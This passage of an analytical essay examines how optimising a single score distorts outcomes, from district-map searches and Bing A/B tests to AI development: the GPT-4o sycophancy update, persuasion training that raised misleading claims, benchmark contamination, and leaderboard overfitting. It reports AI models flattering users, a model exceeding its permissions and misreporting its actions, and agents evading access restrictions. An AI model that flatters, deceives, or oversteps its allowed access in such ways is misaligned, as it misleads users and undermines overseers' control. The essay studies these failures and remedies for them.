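| Pennsylvania, lower house (203) | Republican | 145 | 123 | 145 |
| | Democratic | 98 | 98 | 98 |

The bound on the mean-median difference lowered the maximum on only one of the 18 maps, by one seat. A party can meet the bound and still win every seat. If it has 55% of the vote in every district, its median and mean vote shares are equal, so the difference is zero. The efficiency gap for the same map is 40%.

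Ratliff and colleagues conclude that all four measures can be gamed, because for each one the search reached the unrestricted maximum on at least one map, but that is a weak standard. In Pennsylvania's lower house, the search found 98 Democratic seats with or without any of the bounds, and 98 out of 203 isn't a majority. The efficiency gap did limit the search in many other places. It narrowed the range of Republican seats from 20–34 to 23–30 in Texas, and from 3–12 to 5–8 in Michigan. A range of seven seats in Texas is still a lot to leave to whoever draws the map, but it's half of what the search found without the bound.

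These figures are rough. For three combinations of map and party, at least one bounded search found one more seat than the unbounded search did, so the program doesn't always find the true maximum. It also let congressional district populations differ from the ideal by up to 5%, far more than the law allows.

Tighter bounds on the efficiency gap would rule out more extreme maps, but also ordinary ones. Among 5,000 congressional maps that the program drew for Massachusetts without favouring either party, none had an efficiency gap within 8%, and the same was true for Oklahoma. In Pennsylvania's lower house, neutral maps consistently had a gap in the Republicans' favour, partly because Democratic voters are concentrated in cities. Applying the same bound to both parties can therefore help one of them.

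Finding a reasonable range for a particular state requires generating thousands of neutral maps and seeing what values they produce. Ratliff and colleagues generated 20,000 maps for each set of districts and compared them with the maps in use. Three of the measures flagged the same maps as a simple count of seats would have. The mean-median difference flagged three maps that were within the normal range on the other measures, and did not flag the Pennsylvania congressional map that the state's supreme court had struck down.

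## Evaluation scores in the development of AI models

The program that searched for extreme district maps kept whichever map raised its one score the most. AI developers also keep what scores best, but they do so at several stages of a model's development, using different scores at each, and people decide what to release.

### Where scores enter

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these stages in unusual detail. The company wrote it after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then its flagship model in ChatGPT. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025), who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, expected people to cite OpenAI's account as one of the best summaries of how such release decisions work.

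AI developers first use scores during training. OpenAI, for example, trains a model on a large body of text, then on examples of ideal answers, and then uses reinforcement learning to raise its answers' scores on a set of reward signals. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. Someone has to weight the signals against each other, as the maker of a composite index does. A poor choice of weights does more damage here than in an index, because training acts on the scores automatically and nobody reads most of the answers.

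Next, the developers choose which changes to keep. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and combines them into one candidate model. It runs the candidate through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and treats the results as a proxy for how useful the model will be. Experts also talk to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". If the candidate still looks promising and passes its safety checks, OpenAI runs an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one. It looks at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they prefer, and how they use the product.

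After a model is tested, people decide whether to launch it. In early 2025, only some of OpenAI's tests could block a launch, mostly those for direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to decide whether to launch.

OpenAI doesn't describe how its staff choose between saved checkpoints, or what they have on screen when they meet to decide on a launch. The districting cases have much better evidence on that point. Academic researchers describe comparing checkpoints by score, and AI companies very likely do the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to sound warmer, and tested the versions from the second pass through the data because a score for warmth rose little after that. Researchers can also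 use scores to select training data. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had models write pairs of sales pitches, let simulated customers vote, and trained the models on the winning pitches.

How much people defer to the scores is harder to establish. Lambert thinks that trusting measurements over gut feeling is central to what researchers and engineers do. He talks to many of them, but this is still an insider's impression. A proper answer would require someone to sit in on launch meetings and record which results people bring up.

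### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI had good reason for this, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users also tend to favour answers that agree with them.

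OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This can happen even if nobody touches the main signal. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on thumbs. If thumbs get a weight of w and the main signal gets the rest, the flattering answer has the higher total once

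0.5w > 0.3(1 − w)

which means once w passes 0.375. Below that weight, training still favours frankness. Just above it, training favours flattery, and it keeps pushing that way for as long as it runs. (The numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights.)

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI's early assessment was that they made the model sycophantic only in combination. If a frank answer leads a flattering one by 0.5 and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.2, any one change leaves the frank answer ahead, but all three together put it behind by 0.1. A team that tests the changes one at a time would approve all of them. OpenAI hasn't shown how much each change contributed. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

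Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. If so, the update would be a real example of the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured in the lab. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used these ratings this way before, despite collecting them for years. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI describes the ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models and says it focused too much on short-term feedback this time. So only the form of the signal, or the weight OpenAI gave it, may have been new.

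Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while and the Model Spec explicitly discourages it. Its researchers were also working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but this work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

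The company therefore had to decide whether to act on a set of good results or on a few people's unease. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

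Few real cases have such a good stand-in for U₀, how well the unmeasured aim would otherwise have been met. The previous version was still available, and the same people used both within a few days. The new one was noticeably more sycophantic, so the aim was clearly met less well. It is less certain that the thumbs signal was the main cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has published no test of the update without that signal.

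Scores also contributed at the launch, by reassuring the people who might have stopped it. By OpenAI's own account, the A/B results were decisive, so without them it would probably have given the testers' doubts more weight. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the tests over the vibe checks.

This looks a lot like quantification fixation, since the good news came in numbers and the bad news in words, but a sensible person could have made the same decision without that bias. The testers couldn't say what was wrong, and the users in the A/B test were the people the model was for. We also don't know how often testers felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If they object to four updates in ten and only one in ten is bad, a company that always followed their objections would hold back at least three good updates for every bad one it caught. Lambert wonders whether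 the new version was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only in personal reflection and debate.

He estimates that a company checks roughly a hundred or more signals before a release of this kind. So OpenAI had many measures for the GPT-4o update, not just one number, and they agreed with each other partly because several had the same weakness. A thumbs-up, a preference between two answers and an A/B result all record whether someone liked an answer when they read it, and most people like flattery. Campbell hoped that several imperfect indicators would do better than one, but that works only if their flaws differ.

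Some respected people in AI suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose, to keep users talking. Lambert disagrees, because the people he knows who train models' behaviour are busy with other problems and aren't thinking about user retention. If he is right, the model became sycophantic without anyone choosing it.

### Scores that rise when people get worse service

Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had a similar problem more than ten years earlier. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. In that group, distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Two of the main long-term goals of Bing's executives were its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so a manager who knew only those goals and these results would have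 considered the test a success.

People had to search again because they hadn't found what they wanted, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts now looked useful beside the bad results. Kohavi and colleagues explain the rise in queries by splitting the monthly total into three factors:

queries = users × (sessions / user) × (queries / session)

A session is a stretch of searching that ends with 30 minutes of inactivity. Suppose each user has ten sessions a month with two queries in each, or 20 queries in total. If bad results raise the number of queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22. If users then get frustrated and have only eight sessions a month, the total falls to 17.6, but a short experiment may end before that happens. The experiment also can't show a change in the number of users, because the experimenters set the size of each group.

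Kohavi and colleagues concluded that Bing should try to raise sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. Queries per session is ambiguous because it should fall when people find their answer quickly, but it also falls when they give up.

Bing's bug harmed only the people in the experiment, and nobody proposed to make it permanent, so it shows what the scores would have rewarded rather than damage they caused. The blogger glinden (2012), who had worked at Amazon, recalls that pop-up ads won A/B tests there and stayed on the site for months, until staff could show that they were hurting customers' happiness and long-term revenue. He gives no figures, but unlike the Bing bug, his example describes real displacement, since Amazon kept the ads because of their short-term score.

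Measuring return visits might not have exposed the problem with the GPT-4o update. Bing's users searched again because they knew their results were bad, and users like that will eventually go elsewhere. But if a chatbot tells a user that his terrible business plan is brilliant, he may not realize that the answer is bad and may come back every day.

The people at Bing kept using A/B tests after this, with good reason. According to Kohavi and colleagues, only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metrics they were meant to, although the teams behind them believed in all of them. Kohavi and colleagues built the company's testing platform, so they had an interest in its success, but their figure is a useful warning to anyone who prefers to rely on instinct. However, it reflects how well people predict a metric, which is a different kind of judgement from noticing that a model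 has become a flatterer, as a tester might.

### What else changes when training raises one score

Many things changed at once in the GPT-4o case. In an experiment, researchers can train a copy of a model for a single goal and compare it with the original to see directly how that training affected other qualities.

El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience by playing 20 characters who picked the better of two messages. One training method used only the winning messages. Another also taught the model to predict what the audience thought of each message. El and Zou then had the models write about 1,024 products, candidates or stories that hadn't appeared in training, and GPT-4o checked these messages for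 harmful content. The table gives some results for the second method.

| Setting and problem | Model | Contests won against the original | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
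| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six rows, the model won more often and also misled more often. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article gave at least 78. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but the score didn't measure accuracy. The audience voted without seeing the source material, so an invention that sounded good could win votes with no risk of losing any for being false.

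In the last row, by contrast, Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, perhaps because it had invented so much at the start that there was room to improve. Training to please an audience therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy. In the first row, Qwen's pitches became slightly less honest but were barely more successful.

El and Zou's headline percentages make the effects sound bigger than they are. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6%, but only from roughly 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. The same model's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although these figures come from different training methods. Its election figures for votes and for disinformation come from different models.

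The gain in appeal carries over to real people, at least for sales. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama's pitch 56.2% of the time. It's harder to say how much of the harm came from the voting, because the main comparisons are with the untrained model, and training on randomly chosen pitches might also have made the model a little sloppier.

Ibrahim and colleagues controlled for this problem. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots, had the chatbot's replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on the result. They also trained two of the models on a cold version of the conversations, with direct and unemotional replies. If retraining of any kind made models worse, the cold versions should have become worse too.

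The warm models made more mistakes on all four main tests. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average effect was 7.4 points, and the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The cold models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better, so warmth seems to be responsible. Warm replies were also shorter, but most of the effect remained after adjusting for length.

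The gap widened when users sounded vulnerable or mistaken. When a user mentioned feeling sad, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. When a user suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France, the difference was 11 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which fits the worse conditions better than the plain questions. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 under the more careful title *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

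Ibrahim and colleagues also ran three other common benchmarks:

- MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points.
- GSM8K, a set of maths problems, showed little or no change for any model.
- AdvBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, gave similar refusal rates before and after.

A team with only these three scores would have seen a model become much friendlier with almost no apparent downside. Ibrahim and colleagues take this as a sign that current evaluation practices may miss such problems. That is fair, but the main tests that revealed the errors, including TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, are also widely used benchmarks, so the team could have caught much of the harm with free tests. Finding that sad users get worse answers would have required a less common test, because benchmark questions seldom include expressions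 of sadness.

Both experiments show displacement fairly clearly, since the original models did better on the neglected quality. They don't establish how often it happens in commercial training, because every model tested is small or old by today's standards, and a company would normally train for accuracy alongside warmth or popularity. Before the April update, OpenAI's main reward signal was apparently strong enough to keep flattery down.

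### When a higher score stops meaning a better model

Companies compare their models in public as well as in private. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each model, and many people in the industry and the press treat the resulting ranking as the standard one.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used data from two million of these contests and 243 models. It found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

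If a company privately tests 27 versions of a model and publishes only the best rating, that rating is partly luck. If all 27 are equally good and luck varies their ratings with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best rating will be about 20 points too high on average. If real quality varies as much as luck does, half of the best version's lead over the average version will be genuine on average. Private testing can therefore help a company find a model that people really prefer, and new votes on the released version would gradually reduce the effect of luck. Neither helps customers if they get a different version from the one on the leaderboard, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the two matched.

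The same companies also received more of the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI got about 20% each, while 83 models with openly available weights together got about 30%. To test how much such data helps, they trained models with different proportions of it in the training mixture. When they raised the share from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

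They interpret this as learning the peculiarities of one leaderboard rather than getting better in general. It could be some of both. If Arena's voters ask for the same things as everyone else, a model that learns to satisfy them has learned something useful. But a gain on questions from the same source can't show how much the model improved on other questions, or whether the training made it worse in ways those voters don't notice.

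According to Lambert, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, responded in several ways to clarify, and perhaps dispute, parts of this account. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has valid uses, since it lets people try models in development without knowing whose they are, but they would limit the number of private versions and publish every score. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and that they started the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than they expected. Their motives might have affected their judgement of what is fair, though not the counts of private versions.

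A benchmark with right and wrong answers should be harder to distort than a ranking based on popular vote. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. For each one, a model reads a bug report and changes the code, and it passes if the new code satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and removed the faulty ones. For a while, it was the usual way to show that a model could program.

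By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3, one of the company's older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that was not in the problem description, and others checked for features that the description did not include.

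About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, so a model that wrote correct code for every problem but had no inside knowledge might score only about 84%. These faults were present from the start but mattered little while models were weak. A model that solves 30% of the problems fails 350, and the faulty problems account for at most a quarter of those failures. A model that solves 81% fails about 95, and the faulty problems could account for most of them. As models approached the top score, the remaining differences between them depended more on mistakes in the test.

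Some models could reproduce details of the test problems, which come from public code that companies use for training. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and while working on one it mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description left out. This can happen without cheating, because a company that trains on a large share of the world's public code will include the answers unless it takes care to remove them.

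OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked others to do the same. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same check for leaked answers had found far fewer and less serious cases there, and no model could recite a complete solution. OpenAI admitted that Pro isn't perfect either.

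SWE-bench Verified is a case of Goodhart's law in its original, narrow form, because the relationship between the score and programming ability weakened. It may not involve any displacement, since models could have become much better at programming during those six months while their scores barely rose. However, a team that chose between two checkpoints on a one-point difference would have been selecting partly for memorisation, and could easily have discarded the checkpoint that was better at programming.

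### A model that better persistence did not save

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, although the model was better than its predecessor in some respects. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, head of safety systems, said the model was less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. That improvement is valuable in a model meant to carry out long tasks with little help.

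In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking with the user, and didn't always report accurately what it had done. It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original *Wall Street Journal* report didn't identify them. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying, "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

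Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the choice as one between persistence and staying within authorised limits. Training a model to be persistent could make it less likely to respect those limits. Suppose a user asks a model to fix a report, but the model lacks access to a file. A lazy model would stop there, while a persistent one may look for another way in. If the reward depends only on whether the model finishes the report, training will favour the model that finds one. But the two aims don't have to conflict, since a model could be persistent enough to ask for access and wait. OpenAI hasn't published the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the gain in persistence caused the problems.

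The outcome was very different from April 2025, but in both cases OpenAI followed its test results. In 2025 it had no launch test for sycophancy, and the good scores outweighed the testers' doubts. In 2026 it did test for honesty and for staying within limits, and the model failed those tests. The shelving is good evidence that poor results on one measured aim can outweigh good results on another, but much weaker evidence of how the company would treat a concern it had no test for.

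OpenAI also had reasons for caution unrelated to a dashboard. Its agents had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face in July. Days before the news about GPT-6.1, the company had paused much of the work on its most capable models after another agent got round restrictions on its internet access. After these incidents, the test results would probably have worried OpenAI more than they would have a year earlier.

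An alarming test result doesn't automatically stop a launch, either. On 3 September OpenAI had released the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, even though its tests rated that model Critical for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company strengthened the protections against harmful use and went ahead. Such safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing a model, and they help less when the model itself gives a false account of what it has done.

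## Ways to change what is shown, and how well they work

If people stop looking at scores after a good score has led to a bad launch, they have to decide by judgement, which has faults of its own.

### What a formula does better than an expert

A clinician can read a patient's file and predict whether the patient will relapse, or a formula can make the prediction by combining the facts in the file using fixed weights. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour that compared these two approaches. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. A later meta-analysis of predictions by mental health practitioners also somewhat favoured formulas.

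This is a good reason to keep the numbers. But researchers can only check a prediction against an outcome that someone recorded, such as a relapse, so these studies can't show how well a formula serves an aim that nobody measures. They also compare ways of combining information that someone has already collected. A tester who notices that a model flatters people has information that the formula doesn't include.

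Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, makes a more practical case for using a single number. He imagines a team building an app that finds cat photos. In one version, 95% of the photos labeled as cats are cats, and the app finds 90% of all the cat photos. In another, the figures are 98% and 85%. Neither is clearly better, but a standard average of the two figures is 92.4% for the first version and 91.0% for the second, so the team can pick the first. Without a number, someone would have to try out each new version for hours and still wouldn't notice a rise in accuracy from 95.0% to 95.1%. Ng thinks a lot of progress comes from accumulating dozens of gains that small.

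He also expects the metric to be wrong sometimes. If the more accurate version occasionally lets a pornographic picture through, he would change the metric to penalise this heavily. He advises against going back to choosing by hand for long. This is sensible once somebody has noticed the pictures, but they wouldn't have shown up in the original metric.

### Updating the number less often

Many of Ng's small gains could be luck. If a version is right 95% of the time, its score on 10,000 photos will typically be about 0.2 points too high or too low by chance. Testing two versions on the same photos reduces this error when comparing them, but a team that keeps every gain of 0.1 points will probably keep some that are only luck.

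Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a leaderboard that hides small changes. They designed it for machine-learning contests, in which teams repeatedly submit answers to a set of test questions and the organiser keeps the correct answers secret. The Ladder works like this:

1. The organiser chooses a margin, such as one percentage point.
2. When a submission arrives, the program works out its error rate on the test questions.
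3. If this is lower than the displayed error rate by more than the margin, the program displays the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise the display stays as it was.

Here is how one team's six submissions might go:

| Submission | Actual error rate | Needed to change the display | Displayed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | Any result | 20% |
| 2 | 19.6% | Below 19% | 20% |
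| 3 | 18.8% | Below 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 18.3% | Below 18% | 19% |
| 5 | 21.0% | Below 18% | 19% |
| 6 | 17.7% | Below 18% | 18% |

The team can't tell that its fourth attempt was much better than its fifth. Small gains still count if they add up to more than the margin, but the team won't know which of them helped.

Hiding this information makes it harder to raise a score by guessing. Suppose a contestant answers 4,000 yes-or-no questions by flipping coins, and does this 1,000 times. He keeps the sets of answers that scored above 50%, about half of them, and submits the majority answer to each question. On a leaderboard that reports every score, this would get him about 61%, though he would still score only 50% on new questions. With the Ladder, he learns only which submissions set a clear record. Each record makes the next one less likely, so he has only a few useful sets of answers to combine.

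Blum and Hardt simulated this attack and found that the Ladder's scores stayed close to the truth, while an ordinary leaderboard's didn't. They also proved a limit on how wrong the Ladder's displayed best score is likely to be. This limit increases very little with more submissions, because it grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of their number. On an ordinary leaderboard, 100 times as many submissions can make the error ten times as large.

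A version of the Ladder that sets its own margin with a statistical test was tried on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts such competitions. The ranking barely changed, with only a few swaps in the top ten. But the contest had little overfitting (tuning entries to the luck of a particular test), so this result mostly shows that the Ladder does little damage when there isn't much to fix.

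Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a stricter version on AI agents doing machine-learning research. The agents were told only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. On all eight datasets, they did as well on fresh data as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. This suggests that developers could manage with much less feedback than they usually get. But the agents that saw full scores didn't noticeably overfit either, so there was again little overfitting to prevent.

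The Ladder can fail when the test is small. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, simulated a contestant who submits possible predictors one at a time, keeps the last one that changed the displayed error, and then tries adding each of the others. None of the predictors had any real connection to the outcome. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the displayed error was around 0.4, though the true error was close to 1. They suggest blurring the displayed score by averaging it over random resamples of the hidden data. A cap on submissions would also stop this attack if contestants can't open extra accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds.

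Kaggle protects its final ranking by basing it on a second leaderboard, which *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes as hidden during the contest. Contestants can still chase lucky scores on the public leaderboard until the contest ends.

These methods address only the part of selection that rewards luck. If a test rewards flattery, a more flattering model really does score higher, and the Ladder will report the improvement. Anyone who gets a bonus for a high score also still has the same reason to want one.

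The Ladder might also draw less of people's attention to the number, because the number changes less often, but these experiments didn't measure that. The invented mapmaker's BVAP is a census count, so it has no sampling noise for the Ladder to hide. Still, if her screen updated once an hour, she might spend more of that hour looking at the neighbourhoods. Race-blind drawing removes the figure altogether, but where race and party are closely linked, her party figures would steer her in much the same way.

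A team can also keep displaying the scores and show how uncertain they are. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that luck inflates the top score on 14 AI benchmarks by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. They propose showing adjusted scores and grouping models into tiers. On SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI abandoned, 13 of 173 models belong in the top tier. Tiers could also help with an unmeasured aim. If the invented AI team saw its checkpoints at 71.4 and 70.8 in the same tier, it could choose between them based on the tester's worry about flattery, without anyone having to argue against a higher score.

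### Showing more numbers

If people neglect an aim because it isn't on the screen, an obvious remedy is to put it there. Many companies have tried this with the balanced scorecard, a set of measures covering finance, customers, internal processes, and learning. Divisions share some of these measures, and each has others of its own to suit its strategy.

*The Balanced Scorecard* (Lipe and Salterio, 2000) tested whether people use all these measures. According to a summary on Martin's accounting website, 58 MBA students rated the managers of two divisions of a clothing company. Each division had 16 measures, half shared by both divisions, such as sales growth, and half unique to one, such as catalogue sales. Good results on the shared measures raised the students' ratings, but good results on the unique measures had no similar effect, although both kinds were numbers on the same page.

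Shared measures are easier to use because the reader can compare the two divisions directly. Similarly, when Chang and colleagues made numbers harder to compare in their quantification experiments, the numbers lost their advantage. So a figure on a dashboard won't necessarily affect anyone's decision.

The students may also have ignored the unique measures because they varied so little. Gagne, Hollister and Tully (2006), in *Using the Balanced Scorecard*, point out that every result in the original experiment was above target, by roughly 6.5% in the poor condition and 10.6% in the good one. They repeated the experiment with results 20% above or 20% below target. The ratings out of 100 now depended on both kinds of measure:

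| | Unique measures above target | Unique measures below target |
|---|---|---|
| Shared measures above target | 91.0 | 70.2 |
| Shared measures below target | 75.0 | 68.8 |

The unique measures moved the average rating by 13.5 points and the shared ones by 8.7. The 38 usable responses are too few to conclude that the unique measures had more influence, but the students clearly didn't ignore them. Gagne and colleagues changed the size of the gaps and let results fall below target at the same time, so we can't tell which change got the students' attention.

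Explaining what a measure is for can also help. Banker, Chang and Pizzini, in a paper also called *The Balanced Scorecard*, confirmed that evaluators rely more on shared measures than on unique ones. But evaluators who received detailed information about how the measures related to a division's strategy gave more weight to the strategic measures than to the shared ones. So an AI team that adds a flattery score to its dashboard should probably explain next to the score why flattery matters.

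Showing more numbers mainly helps by drawing attention to more aims. It may also make people less likely to confuse a measure with its aim, because they have to think about what each measure means when two of them conflict. Paying people on several measures had a similar effect in Choi and colleagues' experiments. But aims that still have no number don't benefit, and they could suffer if the new figures take up time people used to spend on them. If the team then combines all the figures into one total, it will again pick whatever scores highest.

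Showing more numbers also makes overfitting easier. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, explain that the Ladder works because few submissions can set a record on one score. If people can weight accuracy, safety and cost as they like, many more submissions can set a record under some weighting, and each record reveals a little about the hidden test.

Allouah and Duchi attacked four sets of language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models. In one version, the attacker saw the overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw the separate task scores of any submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. The attacker's final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in about 49% of trials with the overall score and 95% with the separate scores. These attacks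 were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary work. The risk is much lower for a team that checks six measures a few dozen times.

### One metric to raise, and limits for the rest

A team can track several measures without combining them into one score. Ng suggests choosing one metric to raise as far as possible and setting a minimum standard for each of the others. In his example, a team choosing among three models picks the most accurate one that runs within 100 milliseconds.

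He mentions, as something unnatural, a total made by subtracting half the running time from the accuracy. Working it out for his three models shows how badly this can go:

| Model | Accuracy | Running time | Total with time in milliseconds | Total with time in seconds | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80 ms | 50 | 89.96 | Yes |
| B | 92% | 95 ms | 44.5 | 91.95 | Yes |
| C | 95% | 1,500 ms | −655 | 94.25 | No |

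Model A has the best total if the team measures time in milliseconds, and C does if it measures in seconds. With a time limit, the team would choose B in either unit, because B is the more accurate of the two models that are fast enough. Someone still has to set the limit, and a limit of 90 milliseconds would have led to A. But it is easier to discuss how long a user will wait than how many points of accuracy a millisecond is worth.

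A limit also stops a strong main score from making up for a serious failure elsewhere. In the earlier case of 100 checkpoints, honesty had a correlation of −0.5 with the score, and the highest scorer's honesty was 1.25 standard deviations below average. If the team can measure honesty accurately and rejects every checkpoint that is below average, the expected honesty of the highest scorer among the rest is about 0.5 standard deviations above average, but its expected score is about 2.3 instead of 3.55.

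However, a checkpoint picked at random from those that pass would have an expected honesty of 0.8. The winner is closer to the limit because only the score counts once a checkpoint has passed. Selection therefore still favors less honest checkpoints among those that pass, but it can't choose one below the limit. If the honesty test is noisy, some checkpoints that measure just above the limit will actually be below it, so a careful team would set the limit a little higher than it needs.

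People who can adjust their work as they go will also often stop near the limit. Kincaid, the outside mapmaker in Texas, did this when he added a county to keep one district just Republican enough. The limit also has to be on a good measure. When Ratliff and colleagues searched for extreme district maps, limiting the efficiency gap often helped, but limiting the mean-median difference hardly ever did.

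In an A/B test, a limit of this kind is usually called a guardrail. Bing could have used one against the bug that raised revenue by making the search results worse. It might block any change that lowers sessions per user by more than 0.5%, however much money the change makes.

That rule would work only if the test were large enough to detect such a loss. Suppose users average ten sessions a month, with a standard deviation of ten. With 1,000 users in each group, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 4.5%, so a real loss of 2% could easily go unnoticed, and a small company's report of "no significant drop" may be almost no evidence that sessions didn't fall. With a million users in each group, the typical chance difference is about 0.14%.

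Small permitted losses can also add up. If twenty changes in a row each reduce sessions by 0.5%, they all pass, but together they reduce sessions by about 9.5%. The company could catch this by keeping one group of users on the original version throughout and comparing everyone else with them.

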